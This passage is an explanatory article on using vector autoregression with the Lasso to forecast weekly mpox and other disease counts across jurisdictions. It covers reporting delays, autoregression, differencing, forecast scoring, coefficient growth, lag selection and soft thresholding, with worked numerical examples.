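# Vector autoregression with the Lasso for forecasting disease counts in several jurisdictions

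## Weekly case counts and forecasts from a single series

Vector autoregression with the Lasso, or VAR-Lasso, is a statistical method that forecasts several related series together. In public health, the series are usually weekly counts of a disease, one for each city, county, state or other jurisdiction that reports its own cases. Vector autoregression predicts each jurisdiction's next count from the recent counts of all of them. This requires many coefficients, often more than the data can reliably estimate, so the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the size of coefficients, sets most of them to zero. *Early warning of Mpox outbreaks in U.S. jurisdictions using Lasso Vector Autoregression* (Craddock, Wertheim and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to forecast mpox, a viral disease that spreads mainly through close physical contact, in eight U.S. jurisdictions.

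VAR-Lasso extends autoregression, a simpler method that forecasts one series from its own past values. Most of the difficulties in forecasting disease counts already arise with a single series, starting with the counts themselves.

### How a weekly count comes about

People infected with mpox develop a rash about 7.5 days after catching the virus, according to a study of 35 American patients. *Nowcasting and Forecasting the 2022 U.S. Mpox Outbreak* (Charniga, Madewell and colleagues, 2023) drew on that study for forecasts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). After developing a rash, the patient has to find a clinic, which takes a swab. A laboratory tests the swab and sends the result to the local health department, which reports it to the state. The state then reports it to CDC.

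Rohrer (2025), in *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak*, measured the delays for 3,305 New York City residents diagnosed between July and September 2022. The median delay from swab to report was four days. The health department learned the date of a patient's first symptoms a median of ten days after they began, usually by phoning the patient. Adding these ten days to the 7.5 days from infection to symptoms is imprecise, since the two figures describe different patients, but it suggests that a case that comes to light today began as an infection about two and a half weeks ago.

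Counts for the newest weeks are also incomplete. In early August 2022, the leaders of the New York City health department asked whether the mpox outbreak had peaked. They couldn't tell from the daily case curve, because reporting delays make the curve drop at the end whether or not infections are falling.

The share of cases missing from first reports depends heavily on the disease. Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle (2022) compared first reports with final counts in *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*. For dengue in Puerto Rico between 1990 and 2009, only about 5% of the eventual cases were reported within a week of diagnosis. For influenza-like illness in the United States, the first report included roughly 70–90%. Epidemiologists call the later additions backfill. Revisions can also lower the counts, as they often did in Vermont in the 2017–18 season.

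The weekly national counts are provisional, according to CDC's *About Notifiable Infectious Diseases and Conditions Data*, and state staff reconcile them with local records only after the year ends. A case's date may be that of first symptoms, diagnosis, laboratory result, or report to the jurisdiction or to CDC, depending on the place and the disease, so counts for the same week in two states may reflect different stages of illness. Charniga and colleagues also found that some jurisdictions reported many cases at once during the 2022 outbreak, which caused spikes in the series that did not reflect the spread of the virus.

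Chance also affects weekly counts, and it matters most where counts are small. San Diego County had 59 mpox cases in 2023, a little over one a week, but twelve of them fell in a single week in October. A health official in Iceland, interviewed about COVID-19 for *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (Christen, Ombajo and colleagues, 2026), described the country's daily numbers as "like a sawtooth". White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, scored series from 0% for pure noise to 100% for a perfectly regular wave. Places with more people tended to score higher, but scores also varied between seasons in the same place. For influenza admissions in California as a whole, the score was 41.6% in the 2017–18 season and 19.5% in 2021–22.

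### What a health department does with a forecast

A forecast's horizon is how many weeks ahead it predicts. Health departments mostly use horizons of one to four weeks. *Infectious disease forecasting to support public health*, a study of malaria and diarrhoeal disease in Mozambique, recommends two- and four-week forecasts for moving supplies, managing outbreaks and planning care. It describes eight- and sixteen-week forecasts as less reliable and suitable only for broader planning.

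Forecasts can inform both large and routine decisions. California's health department used projections of intensive-care capacity to support the regional stay-at-home order of winter 2020–21, according to *CalCAT* (Linton and León, 2026), an account of the state's modelling dashboard by two of its staff. Officials in Madagascar used daily COVID-19 forecasts to adjust where ambulances went. San Diego County officials told Craddock and colleagues that early warning of mpox would help them time their messages, outreach and vaccination campaigns.

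If two weeks or more pass between infection and report, most of the people counted in a two-week-ahead forecast of mpox cases already have the virus when the forecast is made. A vaccination drive that starts that day comes too late to prevent most of those infections, but it can protect the people whom these patients would otherwise infect.

### Autoregression and least squares

The same biology explains why past counts help with forecasting. Charniga and colleagues used an estimate of about seven days between the rash of one mpox patient and the rash of the person that patient infected, so last week's cases are roughly the source of this week's.

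An autoregression (AR) turns this into an equation:

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \phi_2 y_{t-2} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the count in week $t$. The lag is the number of weeks back, so $y_{t-1}$, the count one week earlier, is at lag 1 and $y_{t-2}$ is at lag 2. The largest lag in the equation, $p$, is the lag order. The constant $c$ and the coefficients $\phi_1$ to $\phi_p$ are estimated from the data, and $e_t$ is the part of $y_t$ that the past counts do not explain.

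The standard way to estimate the coefficients is least squares, which chooses the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors. With only one lag, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose a county reported 4, 6, 5, 7 and 8 cases in five successive weeks (invented numbers). Pairing each week with the next gives four pairs, in which the earlier weeks average 5.5 and the later weeks 6.5. Multiplying the two differences from these averages in each pair and adding the products gives 2.0. The squared differences for the earlier weeks add up to 5.0. Then $\phi_1 = 2.0/5.0 = 0.4$, and $c = 6.5 - 0.4 \times 5.5 = 4.3$.

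| Week before | Actual count | Fitted count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 6.7 | −1.7 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 8 | 7.1 | 0.9 |

The squared errors add up to 4.2, the smallest sum possible for a straight line fitted to these four pairs. The forecast for next week is $4.3 + 0.4 \times 8 = 7.5$ cases. Next week's count isn't known yet, so the forecast for the week after uses 7.5 in its place, which gives $4.3 + 0.4 \times 7.5 = 7.3$ cases.

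The calculation depends on the final 8, the count that later reports are most likely to change. If the department usually has 80% of its cases by this point, the 8 will probably grow to 10, and the forecast for next week should have been 8.3. Dividing the early count by the share that has usually arrived is the simplest correction that Beesley and colleagues tested. They also tried leaving out the latest weeks, and running the forecast on many plausible completed versions of the data so that it reflects the uncertainty about missing reports. Correcting almost always improved the forecasts, but rescaling is unreliable when only a small share of cases has arrived. At 5%, as in the Puerto Rican dengue data, one extra early report raises the estimate by twenty cases.

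### Stationarity and differencing

The forecasts of 7.5 and 7.3 are odd because they decline, although the last three counts rose from 5 to 7 to 8.

It does so because an autoregression with a coefficient between −1 and 1 pulls every forecast toward a fixed level, here $4.3/(1-0.4)$, or about 7.2. That is sensible if the series is stationary, meaning roughly that its average, its spread and the relation between neighbouring weeks stay the same over its whole length. Outbreak counts tend not to be stationary. The United States had 30,069 mpox cases in 2022 and 1,747 in 2023, so the average across the two years is far from both counts.

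The usual remedy is differencing, which means modeling the change from each week to the next instead of the count. Lancaster University's *Descriptive statistics for stationary time series* gives the example of prices, which keep rising while their monthly increases look much more alike from one period to another. The county's changes are +2, −1, +2 and +1. Fitting these by least squares, again with one lag, gives forecast changes of about +0.7 and +0.9. Adding them in turn to the last count gives 8.7 cases next week and 9.6 the week after.

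So the same method applied to the same five numbers can forecast a fall or a rise, depending on whether the forecaster differenced first. Five weeks of data are too few to tell which is right. With longer series, forecasters can test for stationarity, and the best-known test is the augmented Dickey–Fuller test. Craddock and colleagues ran it on their mpox series, White and León ran it and a second test on hospital data, and both teams then differenced their data once.

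Differencing doubles the variance of the noise if the noise is independent from week to week. It also turns a lone spike from a bulk upload into a jump and then a drop, so one odd value becomes two. This is a real problem for a county with one or two cases a week, and forecasters often smooth the counts before differencing them.

### Scoring a forecast against a simple rule

A good fit to past weeks is weak evidence that a model forecasts well. The simplest rule predicts that next week's count will equal this week's. On the four pairs in the table, its errors are 2, −1, 2 and 1, and their squares sum to 10, compared with 4.2 for the fitted line. But the comparison is unfair because the rule is itself an autoregression, with $c = 0$ and $\phi_1 = 1$, and least squares picks the $c$ and $\phi_1$ that give the smallest sum on those same weeks. The fitted line's sum therefore could not have been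 larger than the rule's.

A fair test of a forecasting model uses only weeks that were not used to fit it. One option is to hold back the last part of the data and test on it once. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that a poor model can win such a test because of an outlier or a sudden shift in level. In rolling evaluation, the forecaster fits the model to the data up to some week, makes a forecast, records the error, then adds one more week and repeats the process. Craddock and colleagues began with the data for 2023 and rolled through 42 weeks of 2024, each time fitting only to data up to two weeks before the week being forecast.

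Rolling through a finished dataset gives the model complete counts for weeks that were still incomplete at the time of the forecast. A strict test requires the counts as they stood on each forecast date, but often nobody saved them. CDC staff saved copies of the mpox data only occasionally in 2022, so they have no full history around the peak. Their forecast of 11 October was too low, and Charniga and colleagues offer the difference between the data available that day and the later record as one possible explanation.

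The naive forecast carries recent case counts forward, and it is the benchmark for all other forecasts. It has two main forms. The baseline model of the US forecasting hubs for COVID-19 and influenza, which collect forecasts from many teams, centres its forecast on the last week's value. Craddock and colleagues carry forward the average of the last four weeks. For the invented county, the first method gives 8 cases and the second gives 6.5.

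Two summaries of error are standard. Write $\hat{y}_i$ for a forecast, $y_i$ for the count that followed, and $N$ for the number of forecasts. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are then

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |y_i - \hat{y}_i| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

MAE and RMSE are both in cases per week, but RMSE gives large misses more weight because it squares the errors. A model that misses by 2 cases in each of four weeks has an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of 2. Another that misses by 1, 1, 1 and 5 cases also has an MAE of 2, but its RMSE is about 2.6. A health department's choice between these models should depend on how much harm a single large miss would do.

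Neither number means much unless you know how large the counts are. An average error of two cases would have been excellent in New York City in July 2022 but is unremarkable in San Diego County. Percentage errors adjust for the size of the counts, but they require dividing by the actual count, which is often zero. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) show that such measures can become infinite or undefined on ordinary data. They recommend dividing a model's errors by the average error of the naive forecast over the period used for fitting.

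A plain ratio of errors is closely related and easier to read. Relative RMSE is the model's RMSE divided by the naive forecast's RMSE on the same weeks, and relative MAE is the same ratio using MAE. A value below 1 means the model's error is smaller than the naive forecast's.

Charniga and colleagues compared EpiNow2, an elaborate program that models transmission and reporting delays, with a simple regression instead of the naive forecast. Over eight forecast dates the relative MAE was 0.96, so EpiNow2's error was only 4% lower than the regression's. EpiNow2 had the smaller error on six of the eight dates, but near the peak its error was 107.9 cases a day, against 94.4 for the regression. Because counts were highest then, that date affects the relative MAE more than several quiet dates combined.

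### An outbreak that has not arrived yet

If a county has had no mpox cases for $p$ weeks, every past count in its autoregression is zero, so every term with a $\phi$ vanishes and the forecast is the constant $c$. The forecast is the same whether the rest of the country has few cases or the next county has a hundred new cases a week. Changing the lag order or using a longer history would not fix this, because the equation includes no data from other places.

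A forecast from a single series responds to imported cases only after delays in testing and reporting, and by then the virus may have been spreading among residents for weeks. This is Craddock and colleagues' main objection to earlier mpox forecasts, most of which used single series and so had little means of anticipating an outbreak brought in by travellers. More elaborate models of a single place have the same limitation. For example, EpiNow2, as CDC ran it for individual jurisdictions in 2022, did not account for movement between them.

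Other jurisdictions' weekly counts can often supply the missing information, because an outbreak that hasn't reached one county may already appear in another's reports. A forecaster can use those reports by adding the other jurisdictions' past counts, called cross lags, to the equation alongside the county's own past counts.

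## Vector autoregression and the growth of its coefficients

Adding a neighbour's past counts to one county's equation is a small change. A vector autoregression (VAR) makes it for all K jurisdictions at once, which gives K equations:

$$y_t = c + \Phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \Phi_p y_{t-p} + e_t$$

The notation is the same as for a single county, but $y_t$ is now a list of K counts, $c$ a list of K constants and $e_t$ a list of K errors. Each lag has its own matrix $\Phi$, a table of coefficients with K rows and K columns. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ of $\Phi_2$ is the amount by which the forecast for jurisdiction $i$ rises for each extra case that jurisdiction $j$ reported two weeks earlier, if all other past counts stay the same. The diagonal entries, where $i$ and $j$ are the same jurisdiction, are own lags, and the rest are cross lags. If every cross lag is zero, the VAR is K separate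 autoregressions.

The method came from economics. In the 1970s, economists forecast with models of hundreds of equations and relied on theory to decide which variables belonged in which equation. Christopher Sims objected to this in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980) and proposed VARs, in which every variable may depend on the past of every other. Christiano, in a review of Sims's Nobel-winning work, ranks that paper as the most influential of those in which Sims proposed VARs. VARs appeal to disease forecasters for a similar reason, since they require only disease counts and not data on travel between counties or an estimate of how contagious the disease is.

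### Two counties worked by hand

Suppose that two counties, A and B, follow these equations (invented numbers):

$$A_t = 0.5A_{t-1} + \text{error} \qquad B_t = 0.4A_{t-1} + 0.5B_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

The counts are deviations from each county's average, so a value of 10 means ten cases above average, and the constants drop out. The matrix is

$$\Phi_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

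The 0.4 in row 2, column 1 is the cross lag from A to B. The zero in row 1 means that B's past counts do not help forecast A.

This week the count is 10 in A and 2 in B. Next week's forecast is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ for A and $0.4 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$ for B. Putting these forecasts into the same equations gives the forecasts for the week after, which are $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ for A and $0.4 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 5 = 4.5$ for B.

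| | A | B | B without the cross lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest count | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| One week ahead | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Two weeks ahead | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

B's forecast more than doubles with the cross lag. It would otherwise fall by half each week, because B's own history contains no sign of the outbreak in A.

Deleting the cross lag but keeping the 0.5 puts the single-series method at a slight disadvantage. A forecaster who had only B's history would re-estimate B's own coefficient, which would pick up some of A's influence. If the two errors are independent and equally variable, a long series would give a coefficient of about 0.58, and the forecasts, 1.2 and then 0.7, would still fall. Under the same assumptions, the variance of B's one-week forecast error is about 20% larger without A's counts, and adding more of B's own lags barely narrows the gap.

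Using A's counts also makes the forecast for B depend on how complete A's latest reports are.

### Forecasts several weeks ahead

The two-week forecasts in the table are iterated, like those for the single county, with one-week forecasts used in place of the counts not yet observed. Lütkepohl (2005) gives this as the standard method in *Estimation of Vector Autoregressive Processes*. The alternative is a direct forecast, which uses a separate regression for each horizon. For two weeks ahead, the regression would predict each week's count from counts at least two weeks older.

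In the example, both methods give the same two-week forecast for B. Substituting the one-week equations into themselves gives $0.4A + 0.25B$, which is again $4 + 0.5 = 4.5$. A direct regression on a very long series would estimate the same two coefficients.

With real data, the two methods give different forecasts. Iterating repeats any mistake in the one-week equation, such as a missing lag, and the mistake can grow with the horizon. A direct regression avoids this because the forecaster fits it to the target horizon, but it loses a few more rows of data, and each horizon needs its own set of coefficients. A health department that only needs forecasts for B can fit direct regressions for B alone, whereas iterating to week two also requires a forecast for A, so the department would have to estimate every equation in the system.

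### Stability

In a VAR, forecasts can grow without limit even if every own coefficient lies between −1 and 1, a range that prevents such growth in a single series with one lag. Suppose counties A and B each have an own coefficient of 0.5 and a cross-lag coefficient of 0.6 on the other county. If both are at 10 this week, the forecast for each is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 10 = 11$ next week, 12.1 the week after, and about 26 after ten weeks, because each county's cases raise the other's forecast.

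The general condition for stability is that all the eigenvalues of the coefficient matrix are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which multiplying by the matrix stretches or shrinks a particular combination of the series. In the first example, both eigenvalues are 0.5. In the second, they are 1.1 and −0.1, and the 1.1 corresponds to the 10% weekly growth. With more than one lag, the forecaster stacks the $\Phi$ matrices into one larger matrix and checks its eigenvalues in the same way.

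Least squares can easily produce an unstable VAR when most of the data come from the rising part of an outbreak. Such a model may forecast accurately one week ahead, but it predicts exponential growth with no peak when iterated for two months.

### Errors that jurisdictions share

A holiday weekend can close clinics in A and B at once, so that both counts fall below their forecasts. A VAR allows for this because the errors of different jurisdictions may be correlated within a week, though not from one week to the next.

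The forecaster can estimate the K equations separately, with one ordinary regression per jurisdiction. Lütkepohl credits Arnold Zellner with proving in 1962 that this gives the same coefficients as joint estimation when every equation has the same predictors.

The correlation between the counties' errors affects the uncertainty of regional totals. If two counties' errors each have a variance of 1 and are independent, the error in their total has a variance of 2. With a correlation of 0.5 the variance is 3, so a range around the total should be about 22% wider. Correlated errors also limit how much cross lags can improve the forecasts. If travellers start outbreaks in both counties in the same week, neither county's past counts help predict the other's outbreak.

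### Granger predictors

A is a Granger predictor of B if A's past counts improve the forecast of B beyond what the other predictors in the model give. The economist Clive Granger introduced the idea in 1969. In a VAR, A is a Granger predictor of B exactly when B's equation has a nonzero coefficient on at least one lag of A, as Davis, Zang and Zheng (2012) explain in *Sparse Vector Autoregressive Modeling*. In the example, A is a Granger predictor of B, but B is not a Granger predictor of A.

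Least squares almost never returns a coefficient of exactly zero, so forecasters who use it need a test to judge whether a coefficient could be zero. For example, Lütkepohl fitted a VAR with two lags to quarterly data on investment, income and consumption in West Germany from 1960 to 1978. To find out whether income and consumption help to forecast investment, he tested whether all four of their coefficients in the investment equation could be zero. The test statistic was 1.59, below the value of about 2.5 needed to rule this out at the usual 5% level.

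Whether jurisdiction A's past counts help to forecast jurisdiction B's depends on which other series are in the model. Suppose infections spread from a large city to A within one week and to B within two. In a model of A and B alone, A's counts would help to forecast B's. Once the city's counts are included, A's may add nothing. A Granger predictor, a series whose past values improve the forecast of another, is therefore not necessarily a source of infection.

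### Counting the coefficients

Each equation has one constant and, for each of the $p$ lags, K coefficients. That makes $Kp + 1$ per equation and

$$K(Kp+1)$$

in the whole VAR.

Each extra lag adds $K$ coefficients to every equation and also removes one row of data. The first row is for week $p+1$, because earlier weeks lack a complete set of past counts, so $n$ weeks of data give $T = n - p$ rows. Least squares needs at least as many rows as an equation has coefficients, so $n$ must be at least $(K+1)p + 1$.

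| Jurisdictions (K) | Lag order (p) | Coefficients per equation | Coefficients in total | Minimum weeks of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 72 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 33 | 264 | 37 |
| 8 | 25 | 201 | 1,608 | 226 |
| 52 | 4 | 209 | 10,868 | 213 |
| 52 | 25 | 1,301 | 67,652 | 1,326 |

Craddock and colleagues modelled eight jurisdictions. The last row has 52 jurisdictions, enough for the fifty states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, and 25 weekly lags, or about half a year. It would require more than 25 years of weekly counts.

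Doubling the lags roughly doubles the total, to 520 coefficients for eight jurisdictions with eight lags. Doubling the jurisdictions instead roughly quadruples the total, to 1,040 for sixteen jurisdictions with four lags, because there are twice as many equations and each has almost twice as many coefficients. Sims himself called this "profligate parameterization", a phrase that Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues (2014) quote in *High Dimensional Forecasting via Interpretable Vector Autoregression*.

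The total number of coefficients somewhat overstates the problem, because each new jurisdiction also adds its own series of counts. The difficulty for least squares depends on the number of coefficients in each equation relative to the number of rows. Doubling the jurisdictions raises this ratio about as much as doubling the lags.

### More coefficients than rows

If an equation has more coefficients than rows of data, least squares has no unique solution. For example, suppose the only data for the two counties are two weeks of counts, in which A went from 10 to 5 and B from 2 to 5. B's equation has two unknown coefficients, $a$ on A's past count and $b$ on its own, but only one row to estimate them from, $10a + 2b = 5$.

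The true values, $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.5$, satisfy this equation, but it also holds for $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, and for $a = 0$ and $b = 2.5$. All three pairs fit the past perfectly, but their forecasts for B next week are 4.5, 2.5 and 12.5. The equation has infinitely many other solutions, and the data give no reason to prefer any one of them.

Models reach this limit quickly in practice. Craddock and colleagues had one year of weekly counts for eight jurisdictions when their rolling evaluation began. With five lags, each equation has 47 rows of data for 41 coefficients, but with six lags it has 46 rows for 49 coefficients.

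### What estimation noise costs

Forecasts get worse well before that point. Lütkepohl calculates how much worse by splitting the one-week forecast error into two parts. The first is next week's error $e$, with variance $\sigma^2$, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the true coefficients. The second is the difference between the forecasts from the true and the estimated coefficients. The two parts are uncorrelated because the forecaster estimates the coefficients before next week's error occurs.

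To find the size of the second part, let $z$ be the list of the $Kp+1$ predictors in an equation, counting the constant as a predictor that always equals 1. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix of the average products of these predictors with one another. In a long series, the errors in the estimated coefficients have a covariance matrix of about $\sigma^2\Gamma^{-1}/T$. The error that they add to a forecast therefore has a variance of $\sigma^2 z'\Gamma^{-1}z/T$. Averaged over typical weeks, $z'\Gamma^{-1}z$ is simply the number of predictors, $Kp+1$. Adding the two parts gives

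$$\text{expected squared error} \approx \sigma^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{Kp+1}{T} = \sigma^2\,\frac{T+Kp+1}{T}$$

With eight jurisdictions and 100 rows, the factor for squared error is 1.09 with one lag and 1.33 with four, which raises RMSE by about 4% and 15%. Going from one lag to four therefore improves the forecast only if the extra lags reduce $\sigma^2$ by at least 18%.

Each coefficient adds $\sigma^2/T$ to the expected squared error, whether its true value is large or zero. For county B, with 100 rows and $\sigma^2$ in the full model taken as 1, the expected squared error is about 1.23 using only its own past and 1.03 with one lag of A's counts added. Adding one lag from each of twenty unrelated jurisdictions brings the error back to 1.23. With four lags per jurisdiction, four unrelated jurisdictions are enough to erase the gain. The online textbook chapter *Vector Autoregressions* therefore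 recommends care over which variables to include. That is easier in economics, where theory offers some guidance, than in a new outbreak, when nobody knows which places affect each other.

The formula is an approximation for long series and gives too small a factor for short ones. When an equation has as many coefficients as rows, the formula gives a factor of only 2, although least squares then fits all the past noise exactly and its forecasts can be very far off. The factor can be calculated exactly for a simpler case, a regression with independent, normally distributed predictors. For the two examples with 100 rows, the exact factors are 1.10 and 1.50, compared with 1.09 and 1.33 from the formula. For eight jurisdictions, four lags and one year of data, the exact factor is about 3.4, compared with 1.69 from the formula. Lagged disease counts are not independent predictors, so the exact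 figures are only a rough guide.

Lütkepohl tested his approximation on 1,000 simulated pairs of series, each with two lags and 30 observations. His 95% forecast intervals contained about 90% of the outcomes when he ignored estimation noise and about 93% when he allowed for it. With 100 observations, both versions came close to 95%. His derivation assumes that the series are stationary, which disease data often are not, and that the model has the right lags.

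### A full VAR for New York counties

Some forecasters have used VARs without removing any coefficients. In *Improved prediction of new COVID-19 cases using a simple vector autoregressive model*, Kitaoka and Takahashi (2022) forecast daily cases in seven counties in and around New York City. They used eight daily lags, which makes 57 coefficients per equation and 399 in all. Because their data were daily, they had about 500 rows, and the approximate inflation factor was only 1.11. Weekly data for the same period would have given them at most 74 rows.

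They iterated the model for four weeks from each of three dates in the summer of 2021 and compared it with eleven other models whose forecasts the CDC had published. The VAR had a lower RMSE than the others in five counties and was about level with them in Rockland and Westchester, which had fewer cases. In Rockland, the average percentage error of its forecast from the first date was 230%, although the RMSE was only 28 cases a day. In Brooklyn, the RMSE rose from 42 to 159 cases a day between the first and third dates, but the percentage error stayed near 30%, so the larger errors mainly reflect larger counts.

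This result is encouraging for a simple model, but the three start dates are only a week apart, so they amount to little more than one test. Kitaoka and Takahashi also attribute the result to the cross lags, but showing this would have required running the same model on the same data without those lags.

Their counts were not stationary either, but they chose not to difference them. They relied on a theorem that least squares estimates approach the true coefficients in large samples even when the series are not stationary. A forecaster with one or two years of weekly data has much less reason to rely on it.

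### Choosing one lag order for all jurisdictions

The traditional way to keep a VAR small is to limit its lag order. The forecaster fits the model with no lags, then one, then two, up to some maximum, and picks the order with the lowest score on an information criterion. The two best-known criteria are Akaike's (AIC) and the Bayesian one (BIC):

$$\text{AIC}(p) = \log\det\hat\Sigma_p + \frac{2}{T}K^2p \qquad \text{BIC}(p) = \log\det\hat\Sigma_p + \frac{\log T}{T}K^2p$$

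Here $\hat\Sigma_p$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals, and its determinant shrinks as the fit improves. The second term adds a penalty for each coefficient. With 100 rows, BIC's penalty is 2.3 times AIC's, and the Hannan–Quinn criterion's penalty is between the two.

This method can only add or remove a whole matrix of coefficients at a time. Suppose that among eight jurisdictions all the useful predictors are at lag 1, except that B also depends on A's count three weeks earlier. Including that one coefficient means raising the common lag order to 3, which adds 128 coefficients, 127 of them useless. Setting the lag order to 1 would omit the useful coefficient. Any lag order above zero also keeps all the cross lags between unrelated places. With 52 jurisdictions, even one lag means 53 coefficients per equation.

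Nicholson and colleagues see little statistical justification for using a single lag order for all series. Letting each series have its own would be more flexible, but with up to four lags there are 65,536 possible combinations for eight series and about $2 \times 10^{31}$ for 52.

The criteria are also unreliable for short series. Nicholson and colleagues cite earlier findings that AIC then tends to choose too many lags and BIC far too few. Hellstern and Shojaie (2025), in *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion*, simulated ten series with three true lags. AIC chose the right order almost every time once there were at least 2,000 observations, which is about 38 years of weekly counts.

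AIC and BIC stop working when the number of coefficients in each equation gets too close to the number of rows. With one year of counts for eight jurisdictions and five lags, each equation has 47 rows and 41 coefficients, so the fitted errors can vary in only six independent directions. There are eight series of errors, so the determinant of their covariance matrix is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Both criteria would then select the five-lag model, whatever the data. *VARX-L* (2015), a paper on penalized VARs, rules out information criteria once coefficients outnumber the data, and *BigVAR* (2017), which describes software for such models, advises users to switch off the AIC and BIC comparison when $Kp$ is close to $T$.

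The criteria can disagree even when data are plentiful. For the seven New York counties, BIC was lowest at three lags, Hannan–Quinn at eight and AIC at fourteen, the most that Kitaoka and Takahashi allowed. The resulting models have 154, 399 and 693 coefficients, respectively. Kitaoka and Takahashi chose eight lags partly because the time between successive COVID-19 cases plus the delay in confirming them came to about eight days.

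Hellstern and Shojaie measured how such a choice can affect forecasts. They fitted VARs with up to 30 lags to 1,592 days of data on daily changes in COVID-19 cases, hospitalizations and deaths in New York City.

| Criterion | Lags | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 30 | 1.334 |
| Hannan–Quinn | 30 | 1.334 |
| BIC | 24 | 1.301 |
| Hellstern and Shojaie's own | 8 | 1.036 |

The error is the average squared error divided by the variance of the series over the test period. The 30-lag model's error is 29% larger than the eight-lag model's, whereas the formula predicts a difference of only about 5% from estimation noise with about 1,240 rows and three series. The most likely explanation is that the relations between the series changed over four years of waves and changing testing, although the differenced data passed the usual stationarity tests. Even the eight-lag model was no better than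 predicting the average change every day, which would score about 1 on this measure.

One workaround is to choose the lag order from single-series autoregressions, which have few coefficients. *Inference in Non-stationary High-Dimensional VARs* (2023) does this because the standard criteria fail on the full system. In simulations with two true lags, the BIC version was quite accurate. But this method only chooses the number of lags, so every equation still includes all K jurisdictions.

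A forecaster can instead drop coefficients one at a time. Shang, Galow and Galow (2021), in *Regional forecasting of COVID-19 caseload by non-parametric regression*, did this for the same seven counties, using the logarithm of daily cases. Each equation began with three lags from every county, 21 in all, and they removed terms step by step until AIC stopped improving. Manhattan's equation ended with ten terms, including one with a coefficient of −0.27 on Brooklyn's cases two days earlier, so more cases in Brooklyn lowered the forecast for Manhattan. Noise or day-to-day reporting patterns seem a more likely cause of this than contagion.

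With 21 candidate terms, there are about two million possible equations for each county. With eight jurisdictions and four lags, there are 32 candidate terms and about 4.3 billion possible equations for each jurisdiction. Stepwise removal tries only a tiny fraction of them and does not restore a term removed early. The Lasso avoids this search by estimating all the coefficients together.

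## How the Lasso shrinks and discards coefficients

Robert Tibshirani introduced the Lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", in 1996 for ordinary regression. It minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero, so the Lasso selects the predictors and estimates their coefficients in a single calculation.

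Hsu, Hung and Chang (2008), in *Subset selection for vector autoregressive processes using Lasso*, applied the Lasso to VARs. In simulations of short series, its forecasts had smaller squared errors than those of several conventional selection methods. Biologists were already using the same idea. Fujita, Sato and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling gene expression regulatory networks with the sparse vector autoregressive model*, estimated how 94 human genes influence one another from only 48 hourly measurements, so each gene's equation had twice as many coefficients as rows of data. They credit neuroscientists with an earlier application.

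### One row per week

The forecaster first arranges the data in a table with one row per week. Each row contains the past counts of all jurisdictions, followed by the counts to predict. For two counties and two lags, five weeks of invented counts give three rows:

| Week | A, lag 1 | B, lag 1 | A, lag 2 | B, lag 2 | A now | B now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
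| 5 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With K jurisdictions and $p$ lags, there are $Kp$ columns of predictors. Craddock and colleagues had 200, from eight jurisdictions and 25 lags.

Let $x_{j,t}$ be the predictor in column $j$ for week $t$, and $T$ the number of rows. For jurisdiction $i$, the Lasso chooses the constant $c_i$ and the coefficients $b_{ij}$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_t \Big(y_{i,t} - c_i - \sum_j b_{ij}x_{j,t}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |b_{ij}|$$

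The first term is half the average squared error. The second is the penalty, and its weight λ sets its strength. When λ is zero, the method is least squares. When λ is large enough, every coefficient is zero and the forecast is the jurisdiction's average.

### Why some coefficients become exactly zero

The effect of the penalty is easiest to calculate when the predictors are uncorrelated and standardized, which means that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The problem then splits into a separate one for each coefficient. If $z$ is the least squares estimate, the Lasso estimate is the value of $b$ that minimizes

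$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b-z)^2 + \lambda|b|$$

For positive $b$, the slope of this expression is $b - z + \lambda$, so the minimum is at $b = z - \lambda$, provided that $z$ is larger than λ. For negative $b$, the minimum is at $b = z + \lambda$, provided that $z$ is below −λ. If $z$ lies between −λ and λ, moving $b$ away from zero in either direction increases the total, so the minimum is at exactly zero. One formula covers all three cases:

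$$b = \text{sign}(z)\,\max(|z| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. It moves every estimate toward zero by λ and stops at zero.

Ridge regression is an older method that penalizes squared coefficients instead. With the penalty written as $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda b^2$, the minimum is at $b = z/(1+\lambda)$, which is never zero unless $z$ is. With λ = 0.2, the two methods give:

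| Least squares | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| −0.10 | 0 | −0.08 |

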